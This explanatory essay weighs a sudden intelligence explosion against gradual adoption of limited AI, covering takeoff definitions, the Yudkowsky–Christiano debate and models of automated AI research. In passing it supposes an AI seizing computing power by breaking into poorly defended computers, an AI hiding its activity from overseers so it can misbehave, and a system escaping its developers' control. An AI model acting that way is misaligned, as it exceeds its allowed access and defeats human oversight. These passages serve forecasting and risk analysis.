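# Sudden intelligence explosion or gradual spread of limited AI: which is the likelier path to transformative AI?

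## What the question means

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. No AI has yet had an effect of that size, and people who think one will disagree about how it will happen. Some expect a short burst in which AI systems take over the work of improving AI and years of progress happen in months. Others expect systems that are very good at some things and poor at others to spread through firms and households over decades, much as electricity did. The two paths can also overlap, since a system that is good at AI research and little else might still set off the burst.

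### Transformative, general and sub-general

The term "transformative AI" comes from Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving. Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He thought this left a great deal to judgment, so he added a more detailed version, which AI can meet in any of three ways:

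- It could do, unaided, everything human scientists do in developing a technology that then drives such a transition.
- It could do the work behind most of the world's full-time jobs as of 2016, or behind more than half of world wages, at roughly the cost of employing people.
- It is itself the main driver of the transition, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

Only the job-replacing version requires broad ability. Karnofsky intended this: "transformative" refers to a system's effect on the world rather than how general its abilities are. One of his examples is a system that reads the scientific literature, proposes hypotheses and designs experiments. It would qualify if it sped up technology as much as the Industrial Revolution did, even if it were bad at other things.

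The threshold for calling AI "transformative" is very high, and readers tend to miss this. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser complained that people heard talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" and pictured something much smaller. He charted six measures of human well-being and power across recorded history, and the change that followed the Industrial Revolution was much larger than the changes around the Black Death or the two world wars.

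Other writers have proposed numerical thresholds. Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* for Open Philanthropy suggests a roughly tenfold rise in the rate of economic growth, from today's 3% or so to about 30% a year. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, by the economists Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, sets a much lower threshold. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), it requires total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) to grow at least three to five times faster than its historical rate. If that rate is around 1% a year, growth of 3 to 5% would be enough. AI could therefore meet the economists' threshold and fall far short of Davidson's, so some disagreements about whether transformative AI is near are really about which threshold to use. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone had already objected in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial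 Intelligence* (2019) that nobody had made clear what "comparable to the industrial revolution" meant.

A general system, usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), is a single AI system that can do nearly all the mental work people do, including learning new work. Definitions of AGI vary too. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the standard at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and tests AI systems with versions of the test batteries that psychologists use on people. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* also counts a collection of systems that can together do virtually all cognitive tasks. This difference matters because a large enough collection of specialized systems could replace most office workers even if none of them was general.

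Today's large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, don't fit well into either the "narrow" or the "general" category. A chess program is narrow because it only plays chess, while a single language model can write software, translate, summarise contracts and explain physics. Yet *A Definition of AGI*, which scored GPT-4 and GPT-5, found current AI narrower than educated adults overall and far smarter than they are on some specific tasks. Researchers call this profile "jagged". *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) identifies long-term memory storage as a prominent weakness and tasks that draw on knowledge as a great strength. A system that can't retain what it learns would have trouble learning a job, however much it knew at the start. These findings concern systems of 2024 and 2025, and newer models may have filled some of the gaps. *Measuring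 Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes comparing each system with a sample of people on ten separate mental faculties, because a single overall judgement hides so much of this variation.

"Sub-general" is a better term for systems that are very capable at some or many tasks but cannot replace people at all kinds of work. Some writers also call these systems "narrow AI," which can lead readers to confuse them with something like a chess program.

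### Good's argument for an explosion

The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, the machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The argument requires the design process to repeat, with the first AI creating a second, the second creating a third, and so on. Good left this repetition implicit, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) spells it out.

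Good also thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century (quoted on organism.earth). That forecast failed. His argument doesn't depend on the date, but it leaves open how much better each machine would be than the one that designed it. If every round brings a smaller gain than the last, the process peters out.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) explains the difference between sudden and gradual progress by comparing AI research to a nuclear pile. The pile's behaviour depends on *k*, the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. AI research similarly "fizzles" if, for example, exponentially more effort produces only steady gains. If returns are slightly above 1, AI adds its labour to that of the rest of the world and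 growth gradually rises, which Yudkowsky calls combustion. If returns are well above 1 and reinvestment is quick, there is an explosion.

His example also shows that a self-sustaining process can be slow if each round takes long enough. In the first man-made chain reaction, at Chicago in December 1942, *k* was 1.0006 and the neutron level doubled every two minutes, slowly enough for Enrico Fermi's team to watch it and shut it down. Growth was this slow because it depended on the small share of neutrons that emerge late. If *k* had been 1.0006 for the immediate neutrons alone, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. For AI, the length of a round depends on whether the next improvement needs only new code or also a new chip factory.

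An intelligence explosion is AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. Yudkowsky separates it from a general economic speed-up. The economist Robin Hanson has modelled such a speed-up, in which an economy of computer-emulated human brains doubles in size within months, without any mind in it smarter than a person. Good's version involves a machine that beats people at everything, but skill at AI research would be enough to start the loop. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, leading AI companies increasingly talk about having AI do more of the work of building its successor. The idea has moved a long way from the fringe. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) has co-authors including the neural-network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki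 of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

### Four questions inside "fast or slow"

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Most of the literature is about whether takeoff will be fast or slow, but people mean different things by those words. Matthew Barnett compiled *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* because when he pressed people who argued for one or the other, he repeatedly found that they meant something he hadn't expected. The debate covers at least four separate questions.

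One question is whether progress breaks with its trend. Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, calls an advance a discontinuity if it pushes some measure of progress substantially above what past progress would suggest. She measures the size of the jump in years, so a ten-year discontinuity brings at once the progress that would have taken ten more years at the old pace. Whether an advance counts as a discontinuity depends on which period one extrapolates from. Barnett points out that technology moved much faster in the nineteenth century than in the eighteenth, so a forecaster who extended the eighteenth-century trend would have failed to predict the Industrial Revolution.

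Takeoffs can also be classified by how long AI takes to get from roughly human level to an intelligence vastly greater than all of humanity's combined. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff fast if this takes minutes, hours or days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries.

Scenarios also differ in where the change happens. In Yudkowsky's classic scenario, one system in one project outruns everyone else's ability to control it. Hanson objected that no project, or small set of projects, would get so far ahead of the rest of the world. People who class him under "slow takeoff" often forget that he did not object to speed, since his own scenario has an economy that doubles in months.

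Lastly, the speedup may be in what AI can do or in its effect on the world. The *Takeoff speeds report* distinguishes the two as "capabilities takeoff speed" and "impact takeoff speed". Davidson thinks impact is probably more important and harder to forecast, because more things influence it.

A takeoff can be both fast and continuous. Davidson forecasts about three years from AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them, and significantly superhuman AI within a year after that, with no jump along the way. Astral Codex Ten's *davidson on takeoff speeds* compares this path to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though each point is only slightly higher than the one next to it.

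AI's abilities can also improve suddenly while its effect on the world grows slowly. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky observed that people can already design a vaccine in a day, and that the rest of the wait is "bureaucratic time rather than technology time". An AI that cut the day to an hour would be a striking advance, but patients would get their injections at about the same date as before. Davidson describes the same thing across a whole economy, where regulation and safety concerns hold back advanced AI and give way only over many decades. He also allows for the reverse, in which firms adopt each generation of AI more quickly than the last and the effect speeds up faster than the ability does.

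### Christiano's doubling test

Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), proposed in 2018 to distinguish slow from fast takeoff by the growth of world output. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles, and fast otherwise. In a slow takeoff, an eight-year doubling should likewise come before a two-year one. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, and a one-year doubling means 100%.

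A reply under the forum post *a slow takeoff might still look fast* considers a case in which AI labour substitutes perfectly for human labour, so total output is the sum of the two, and AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling of total output then occurs when AI output rises from 100% to 300% of human output, taking the total from 2 units to 4. Four years before the start of that year, AI output was about 1% of human output and the total was barely above 1. With a little ordinary human growth, the economy has therefore already doubled over those four years, so takeoff counts as slow, though only just. If AI output instead grows tenfold a year, the one-year doubling begins when AI output is only an eighth of human output, and hardly anything has shown up in the statistics beforehand. Smooth growth in AI output can therefore count as either a slow or a fast takeoff, depending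 on its rate.

Davidson generalises the test using the ratio between successive doubling times. If the economy doubles in 24 years, then 8, then 2, then 1, the ratios are 3, 4 and 2. He calls ratios of 4 or more fast and ratios of 2 or less slow. Christiano's best guess in 2017 was a ratio of about 2 throughout, while Davidson expects a couple of ratios of 3 or 4 during the transition.

"Slow" is a poor label, since it describes growth of 19% a year, more than six times today's rate, with faster growth to follow. *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios*, a table on Issa Rice's wiki, quotes Christiano as calling an intelligence explosion "very likely", but he thinks the world would no longer look normal by the time it happened. In the 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky mainly expected growth to stay near 5% a year, with no four-year doubling, until a superintelligent system abruptly ends the world. A third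 view, which Barnett calls "no takeoff", fits the test badly because its holders expect that output will never double in a single year. Critics also object that output lags behind AI's abilities.

### Five positions

Yudkowsky is the best-known defender of a sudden jump in ability. Such a jump differs from an explosion driven by automated AI research, although people often merge the two. According to AISafety.info, Yudkowsky now thinks that ordinary improvement of AI by humans may produce a big enough leap before self-improvement gets going, while Christiano expects self-improvement without the leap. Christiano expects steady acceleration across the whole economy. Eric Drexler, an engineer, expects many limited systems before any general one, so that each task will have a specialised service that does it better before a single system can do them all. The remaining position is that adoption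 will be slow, even if progress in the laboratory is very rapid.

The table gives the typical answer for each position. People who hold the same position differ, and some positions include no answer to a question that is central to another.

| Position | Break in the trend? | Calendar time | One project or the whole world? | Ability or effect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden jump in ability | Yes | Very short, perhaps days | One project | Ability leaps; output stays near trend until the end |
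| Explosion driven by automated AI research | Not necessarily | Years of progress in months or less | Open; greater speed favours a few leaders | Ability first; effect may lag |
| Steady acceleration across the whole economy | No | Years of rising growth, then very fast | Whole world | Both, with effect visible early |
| Many limited systems before any general one | No | Open | Many developers and services | Ability, task by task |
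| Decades of slow adoption | Not in effect, even if ability jumps | Decades | Whole world, firm by firm | Effect |

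## The case for a sudden jump in ability

In a series of blog posts in 2008, Yudkowsky and Hanson debated how an AI revolution would unfold. Hanson expected many inventions to add up over decades. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Yudkowsky expected AI to far surpass human ability in somewhere between a few hours and a few years, depending on when one starts counting. People in the debate call this "FOOM". Several writers now share Yudkowsky's conclusion, but for different reasons. Some of their arguments depend on AI improving itself, while others would hold even if human engineers did all the work.

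Bostrom offers a simple way to sort these reasons in *Superintelligence* (2014). The rate at which a system's intelligence *I* grows equals the "optimisation power" *O* working on it, divided by its "recalcitrance" *R*:

dI/dt = O / R

Optimisation power (*O*) is skilled design effort, whether it comes from people or from the system itself. Recalcitrance (*R*) is the system's resistance to improvement. Growth can suddenly speed up because *R* falls, as when one insight makes many other improvements easy, or because *O* rises, as when the AI starts contributing more to its own improvement than its designers do. If *R* stays constant and *O* is proportional to the system's intelligence (*I*), growth is exponential. The equation only relates these quantities, and the dispute is over what *O* and *R* will be.

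### From chimpanzee to human

Yudkowsky's favourite argument for a sudden jump does not depend on AI improving itself. Humans and chimpanzees diverged a few million years ago and share, by his figure, 95% of their DNA. Their brains have much the same gross anatomy, though his *Hard Takeoff* (2008) puts the capacity of the human skull at about four times the chimpanzee's. Yet only humans build nuclear power plants. Natural selection favoured brains that were good at making handaxes and outwitting other humans, not at nuclear engineering, but the same brains could also handle chemistry and metallurgy. Because evolution adds only a few genes at a time, Yudkowsky infers that a fairly small change to a mind can make it capable in many fields at once. If AI developers found such a change, a system with scattered abilities could become good at nearly everything.

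Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with Yudkowsky, calls a sudden jump in ability a "sharp left turn". He mainly fears that a system's abilities would carry over to new fields without its good behaviour.

What we can learn about AI from chimpanzees depends on why humans became so much more capable than they are. The obvious candidate is brain size. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkey to chimpanzee, and again from chimpanzee to human. The first increase changed little, but the second produced a species that dominates the planet. If AI is similar, developers could enlarge their models many times with modest gains before one enlargement produced an enormous gain, and they would have no sign beforehand of which one it would be.

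Yudkowsky was more cautious about this in 2008 than he later became. He wrote that the comparison only "lightly suggests" a threshold, because a few million years allow for a lot of adaptation. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, from the same debate, he guessed that there had been many improvements, each leading to others. He also considered that our ancestors might have gained new motives, such as more curiosity, rather than new abilities. In that case, AI wouldn't repeat the jump, but it would be more effective at early stages than our species' history suggests.

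Culture is another possible explanation for human success. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, which lists and answers the proposed reasons to expect a jump, AI Impacts doubts that individual brainpower explains that success. Language lets people pool their inventions, so the gap in ability between human and chimpanzee groups may be far larger than the gap between individuals. Some field evidence fits this. *Chimpanzee material culture* found the technological gap between chimpanzees and human foragers "surprisingly narrow", at least for getting food. If culture explains most of human success, the analogy with AI weakens, since language models already start from an enormous stock of human writing. However, they do not yet match people at adding to what they know, and a system that learned to do so might gain a lot of ability at once.

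Christiano replies that evolution was barely selecting for the abilities behind science, technology and the handing down of knowledge, because these have little to do with a chimpanzee's life. Large, easy gains could therefore lie unused for millions of years, and progress was fast once selection began to favour them. AI developers are trying to make their systems useful, and would take such gains as soon as they could. Astral Codex Ten compares evolution to a company that designs brilliant products but has no sales department. When it finally opens one, sales leap from almost nothing to millions, but only a very odd company would have waited that long. AI Impacts infers that breeding for humanlike success could probably have produced a humanlike but somewhat less capable creature with a chimpanzee-sized brain.

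In his 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky conceded that aiming for generality should change the shape of the curve. But he thinks the reply only explains how AI might avoid the jump, and assumes without argument that smooth progress is the default. Whatever evolution selected for, its results show that a small addition to a chimpanzee-like design can yield something vastly more general.

The disagreement then depends on whether developers would overlook a simple and powerful change until late. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a critique of Christiano's reply, ended with only a small shift towards expecting a very fast takeoff. Christiano's reply looks strong where developers can see which ability they lack and measure progress towards it. It is weaker for gains nobody has thought of, because companies can't pursue them. Christiano has also conceded that his reply is somewhat weaker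 against a comparison between ordinary people and a genius such as John von Neumann, because evolution came closer to selecting for technical talent in humans than in chimpanzees.

### One missing insight

A jump could also come from a single discovery that makes existing parts work together. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky sketches a mind with perception, a library of concepts, memory for events and memory for skills. He supposes that chimpanzees have all of these and that adding reflection gives a human. An AI that reached the same point could then grow a hundredfold as its developers added chips, with some of its thoughts running ten thousand times faster. He compares the discovery to the Wright brothers' aeroplane, which followed prototypes, but not a working aeroplane that flew 80% slower.

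In *Foom and Doom* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that a sudden jump could follow the discovery of a new kind of algorithm. He thinks the human cortex runs a fairly simple learning algorithm, different from those behind large language models, that nobody has yet worked out. Once somebody does, he expects that getting from an unimpressive system to one far more capable than people will take very little further research. Human researchers could do that research themselves, so the jump he describes doesn't require AI to improve itself.

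AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things, but large jumps are rare. A jump would be likely only if intelligence were unusually simple even among simple inventions, and if such inventions caused jumps more often than the record suggests. If present methods already contain the crucial algorithm, further progress depends mostly on adding hardware, which should normally bring gradual gains.

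Christiano (2018) gives an economic answer in *Takeoff speeds*, an essay distinct from Davidson's similarly named report. He argues that a slightly worse version of a thing is easier to make than the thing itself, so somebody will make it first, and that a slightly worse version of an extremely powerful AI would already transform the world. In the 2021 exchange, he accepted that a single trick often rescues an individual AI project that wasn't working, but doubted that this happens at the frontier, where well-funded teams have already made the easy improvements. He thought DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo seemed sudden because a large laboratory had moved into a field where a single programmer could set the record, and that even then the jump equalled only a few years of progress.

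Yudkowsky answers that money doesn't reliably go to the right place. Other companies were spending billions on better software when a small team built AlphaGo, but none of them was trying to build anything quite like it. Even a world with trillions of dollars in AI could leave some approach underfunded. Byrnes's view depends on this, since the algorithm he has in mind lies outside the language models that receive most of the money. Christiano's argument is therefore a much stronger reason to doubt sudden jumps from well-funded approaches than from neglected ones. Christiano also said that he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if research spending rose from $100 billion to $1 trillion within a year, because competitors would have no time to fill in the intermediate steps.

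### Chips and data waiting for an algorithm

An overhang is a stock of resources that today's AI can't use well but that a better algorithm could use at once. Yudkowsky described several in a 2008 post. Neurons fire about a hundred times a second, while processors then ran at two billion cycles a second, so he suspected that a well-designed program running on a medium-sized computer cluster could think much faster than people. He also thought people waste much of the experimental data they collect. Bostrom adds that an AI that learned to read well could quickly absorb the contents of libraries and the internet.

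Yudkowsky writes that hominid brains became about five times larger over some five million years, whereas a successful AI might spread onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes. But more hardware helps only if the program can use it. He writes that he wouldn't fear Cyc, a project that encoded common sense by hand as logical rules, even on a computer the size of the Moon.

In one worked example, an AI running on a thousand processors needs fifty years to make its planned improvements to itself. It then gets ten thousand times as much computing power by breaking into badly defended computers across the internet or by renting capacity legally. Even if this makes its work only ten times faster, the fifty years shrink to five, and each later improvement to its code applies to far more hardware. This version requires self-improvement, unlike the simpler one in which a new algorithm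 suddenly makes existing chips much more useful.

AI Impacts replies that if extra hardware brings outsized gains, developers should already be using huge amounts of it by the time AI is close to human level. A hardware overhang can produce a jump only if something else, such as a new algorithm, suddenly makes the hardware valuable. AI Impacts makes a similar argument about copying software. Once someone has built a human-level AI, they can run it on many machines, but the same is true of any new audio player software, and each copy only replaces a slightly worse version. AI Impacts concludes that mass copying can amplify a jump but is unlikely to cause one.

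This seems right, and it makes the overhang argument depend largely on the missing insight. Developers have also used up some of the overhangs people worried about in 2008 and 2014. Language models train on a large part of the public internet and need very large clusters of parallel chips. If Byrnes is right that a much more efficient algorithm exists, those clusters would become the new overhang, far larger than the one Yudkowsky had in mind.

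### Where self-improvement stops fizzling out

The last of Yudkowsky's main arguments does depend on AI improving AI. Until now, people have improved technology with brains that stayed the same. Yudkowsky compares AI improving AI to reinvesting the income from a bond. If the owner spends the income, total returns grow linearly, *y = mt*, but if the owner buys more bonds with it, then *dy/dt = my* and wealth grows exponentially, as *e* to the power *mt*. He argues that a chain of such feedback loops should either stall quickly or lead to runaway growth, since a gradual takeoff would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength.

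One reader commented under the post that the equation contains no such division. Any positive *m* gives exponential growth, with a doubling time of 0.69/*m*. Doubling takes about ten years at *m* = 0.07 a year and under four days at *m* = 70, and any speed in between is possible. Yudkowsky explained in the same thread that people can comfortably follow only a narrow band of speeds within an enormous range, so AI's growth would probably fall outside it. Another commenter replied that AI starts inside that band, because people do the early work and the human economy supplies the parts.

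Christiano also argues that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it. He expects AI to double the speed of AI research, then double it again after perhaps six months, and again after three more. He thinks AI should overtake human researchers when the two are about equally fast, and sees no reason why this would happen only once AI could double its ability in ten seconds.

Yudkowsky answers that "before" might mean an hour before. He returns to the nuclear pile, where a multiplication factor of 0.999 leads to a very different result from one of 1.001. The size of the difference depends on how many generations have passed. After 100 generations, the first population of neutrons has fallen by about 10% and the second has risen by about 10%. After 10,000, the first has shrunk by a factor of about 22,000 and the second has grown by about as much. If a round of AI improvement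 takes a minute, 10,000 rounds take about a week. If each round needs months of experiments or new chips, people have plenty of time to see which side of the threshold they are on.

Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* explains why he expects rounds of AI improvement to be short. Minds a million times faster than ours would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds, and he finds it absurd that they would still take a year and a half to design the next generation of computer chips. That seems fair for thinking alone, but factories and laboratory tests would not run a million times faster just because their designers thought faster.

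Astral Codex Ten also doubts that AI research has a sharp critical point like that of a nuclear chain reaction. Neutrons are lost if they cause no further fission, whereas a discovery remains available. AI can also help with part of the work, just as interns can do much of a laboratory's work but still need the professor for the hardest problems. A sudden threshold would require a stretch in which better AI adds almost nothing to research, followed by one in which it adds everything. Yudkowsky did propose such a threshold in 2008, the point at which an AI understands AI theory well enough to rewrite the standard textbook. A commenter noted that people might have years or decades of warning before an AI became that good.

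### Small gains with large consequences

Even if an AI's ability grows smoothly, its effects may jump, just as a slightly better boat can be the first to reach the next island. AI Impacts responds that investment can smooth out such jumps. It imagines a gun that becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets exceed 500 metres a second. Manufacturers would spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed, so buyers would get a much better gun at a much higher price, and value for money wouldn't jump. This argument works only where people can see the threshold and profit from crossing it. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, an AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing would have reason to behave well, while an AI sure of hiding everything could misbehave. No developer is trying to reach that threshold, so investment wouldn't smooth the approach to it.

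Other proposed thresholds are less convincing. An AI that has just matched people overall will be far better than they are at some things, but people can usually combine its strengths with their own before then, as drivers did with computer navigation. "Human level" is also not a single threshold, because human skill varies so much. AI Impacts found no argument on its list strong enough to make a large jump more likely for AI than for technology in general, where such jumps are very rare, though it called the question open.

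### The years before the jump

Yudkowsky thinks the last years before the jump could look fairly ordinary. He expects regulation to keep most AI products from changing the economy much, and the decisive system to be a research prototype well ahead of anything on sale. For example, a company might have the technology for a true self-driving car and still be waiting for approval when the world ends. In 2021 he said he would be only mildly surprised if AI were a big deal ten years later without being general. He also expected everyone to die even if progress were gradual and came from many small innovations, a premise he granted Christiano for the sake of argument.

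Yudkowsky gives little weight to a smooth record of progress because a measure can improve steadily without anyone knowing which point on it matters. The essayist Gwern gave the example of perplexity, a score for how well a language model predicts text. GPT-3 roughly continued the existing trend in perplexity, but nobody could have predicted from that trend what the model would be able to do. Yudkowsky adds that even if the world changed abruptly, someone would always be able to find a smooth trend line afterwards.

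Christiano replies that he is willing to predict gradual change in jobs, revenue or any benchmark Yudkowsky names. If Yudkowsky can't propose a better measure, Christiano sees little reason to think that the important abilities develop differently from the observable ones.

Suppose, as a rough illustration, that someone who believes in gradual progress would have given a smooth record a 90% chance beforehand, and someone who believes in an eventual jump would have given it 60%. Observing a smooth record then multiplies the odds in favour of gradual progress by 1.5, so a person who began at even odds would move to 60–40. This is a real but small shift, as Yudkowsky says. But he also counts AlphaGo, GPT-3 and the protein-folding program AlphaFold 2 as evidence for his view, and if surprises like these support it, their absence has to count against it. Christiano complained of this in 2021 and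 asked Yudkowsky to say in advance what he expected. They took about three more months to find a question they could bet on.

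## The case for an explosion driven by automated AI research

Yudkowsky expects a leap in ability that could come before AI contributes much to its own design. Others expect AI systems to take over AI research one task at a time and set off an explosion without such a leap. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson make this case in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), where they argue that an explosion needs only ordinary software improvements, fed back into the research that produces them. *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes a similar process in stages. Chan and colleagues presented the case to policymakers in September 2026, but claimed only that an explosion is possible and that the evidence for it is preliminary and sometimes mixed.

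### Better models, more researchers

AI systems that are good at research add to the effective research workforce, and a larger workforce produces better AI systems. Older technologies had similar loops. Better chips, for example, run better chip-design software. But people still did most of the design work, so faster chips sped up only part of it. As AI takes over more of the research, each advance speeds up a larger share of the work that leads to the next one.

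The argument focuses on software because a company can put an improved model to work on research almost immediately, while a better chip takes years of manufacturing and construction. Eth and Davidson therefore hold the stock of chips fixed and ask whether better algorithms, data and code could keep progress accelerating by themselves. In practice, companies would keep buying chips, which would make an explosion somewhat more likely than in the software-only calculation.

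Chan and colleagues think AI may take over AI research before most other work, because the research is almost all digital, many of its results are easy to score, and the companies doing it have unmatched data on how their own staff work.

In *AI 2027*, AI begins to take over AI research with a "superhuman coder" that automates research engineering. A commenter at Interconnects, who finds the scenario aggressive but plausible, argues that unaided people might need another five years to get from there to an AI that can do all of AI research, and that this is a moderate amount of work for a workforce AI has already sped up. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* says the scenario has progress going from twice the normal speed to a hundred times within a few years, even counting the time needed to train models, and calls this very unlikely. That is a good reason to doubt the scenario's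 numbers, but progress could still accelerate with a much weaker feedback loop.

### How many AI researchers a company could run

Chan and colleagues estimate the size of the automated workforce from tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write. OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10^13 tokens a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 5 × 10^5 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which gives a rough figure for one researcher's working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives

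10^13 / (5 × 10^5) = 2 × 10^7

or 20 million researchers, where leading AI companies employ thousands. Since the number of tokens in a researcher's day could be ten times higher or lower, the range runs from 2 million to 200 million.

The estimate assumes that an AI as good as a top researcher costs no more to run than today's models, and that OpenAI devotes all its capacity to research, leaving none for customers. The first assumption matters because, as Forethought points out, if the earliest such systems need thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, 10 million of them would do the work of only a few thousand people. The workforce could therefore start small and grow as the systems became cheaper to run. Chan and colleagues expect it to grow a hundredfold within months or years if efficiency keeps improving at its current pace. The number of American researchers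 took seven decades to grow that much.

Making the research workforce thousands of times larger would speed up progress by a smaller factor. Eth and Davidson put the current doubling time of software efficiency at about six months, and guess that full automation would cut it to a month or two. Chan and colleagues argue that a large speed-up is plausible because progress would slow dramatically if companies had a tenth of their present researchers. Progress probably would slow that much, but adding researchers may have a smaller effect than removing them, because the additional ones duplicate one another's work and some problems can't be solved until others are.

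### Why the loop might fade or explode

Even a large speed-up could be temporary. To show what determines whether it lasts, Forethought imagines a single AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, software efficiency doubles and the same chips can run two AI researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before, the two researchers need 3 months to write the next 6 papers. The four researchers after them need 4.5 months to write 18, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps growing.

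If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, then 1.5, then about 1.1, and any number of them fit within eight months. Research gets harder in both cases, but progress accelerates if the workforce grows faster than the difficulty. Since the workforce doubles each time, this happens when each doubling needs less than twice as many papers as the one before.

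Chan and colleagues express the same idea with an equation that economists use for research in general:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

*A* is the quality of software and *E* is the effective amount of research labour. The exponent λ measures how much additional labour speeds up progress, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of software quality, E^λ / A^β.

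Today *E* consists mostly of people, and their number doesn't depend directly on *A*. Under full automation it does. If software becomes twice as efficient to run, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so *E* = *kA* for some constant *k*. The growth rate then becomes

k^λ × A^(λ−β)

which rises as *A* rises if λ is greater than β. The ratio λ/β is *r*, the returns to research. It also equals the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1, fades if it is below 1 and stays exponential if it is exactly 1. In Forethought's two examples, *r* works out at about 1.7 for the explosion and 0.6 for the fading case.

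The weakest step is *E* = *kA*. It is safe if software improvements let a company run more copies of the same AI. If the improvements instead make each AI more capable, the step assumes that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion, an assumption Chan and colleagues call "potentially questionable".

### From 4.5 months to a tenfold pace

Chan and colleagues' example uses λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which makes *r* about 1.4. The exponents differ by 0.39, so each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31. Each doubling therefore takes about 76% as long as the one before. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, the recent doubling time for training efficiency.

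A tenfold growth rate requires log2(10) / 0.39, or about 8.5 doublings. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine, which take

4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

After that, AI advances as much in about five weeks as it would in a year at today's pace. The example starts at today's pace, so it leaves out any immediate boost from millions of new researchers.

Most of the acceleration comes at the end. The first 17 months produce 8.5 doublings, which would take a little over three years at today's pace, so progress over that period averages only about twice today's rate. If the equation held indefinitely, software quality would become infinite after about 19 months. That is impossible, so the equation must stop working somewhere near the point where it predicts the fastest progress.

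With *r* = 0.7, the process gradually slows. Its speed also depends on λ, which Forethought in effect sets to 1, so each doubling takes 35% longer than the last. In the table, both cases start with a doubling time of 4.5 months.

| Doubling of software quality | Months if r is about 1.4 | Months if r is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Second | 3.4 | 6.1 |
| Third | 2.6 | 8.2 |
| Fourth | 2.0 | 11.1 |
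| Fifth | 1.5 | 14.9 |
| All five | 14 | 45 |

Progress that slows over time can still be fast at first. Forethought also models *r* = 0.7 with a first doubling of one month, assuming that full automation has already sped up research. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about thirtyfold in a bit under a year. Very roughly, this matches how much the best AI systems now gain in a year from software, chips and spending combined. The same arithmetic gives only about a fourfold improvement in the second year. So even if *r* is below 1, software could still improve in a rapid burst, but the burst wouldn't keep speeding up.

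Chan and colleagues' 17-month figure also depends on an odd value of λ. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers would multiply the pace of progress by 2.6, although one would expect duplicated work to keep the multiplier below 2. Halving both exponents would leave *r* unchanged but increase the time needed to reach the tenfold pace from 17 months to about 32. The example is therefore much more useful for showing how the loop works than for estimating how long it would take.

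### Where the estimates of r come from

Researchers can estimate *r* before AI has automated anything, by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research effort has grown. If software efficiency doubled three times while research effort doubled twice, *r* would be about 1.5.

The exponents in the worked example come from *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025). Ho and Whitfill used the number of papers in a field, counted from the publication database OpenAlex, as a proxy for research effort. They measured results with existing estimates of how quickly the field's algorithms had become more efficient. Their central estimates of *r* ranged from 1.2 to 1.9 across computer vision, reinforcement learning (in which an AI learns by trial and error) and language models.

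The 90% interval for language models runs from 1.07 to 3.21, entirely above 1. The intervals for computer vision and reinforcement learning are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71. They are wide in large part because these fields have only an average rate of software progress, with no reliable yearly measurements. The lack of yearly data also makes it very hard to estimate λ and β separately, and probably explains the odd λ.

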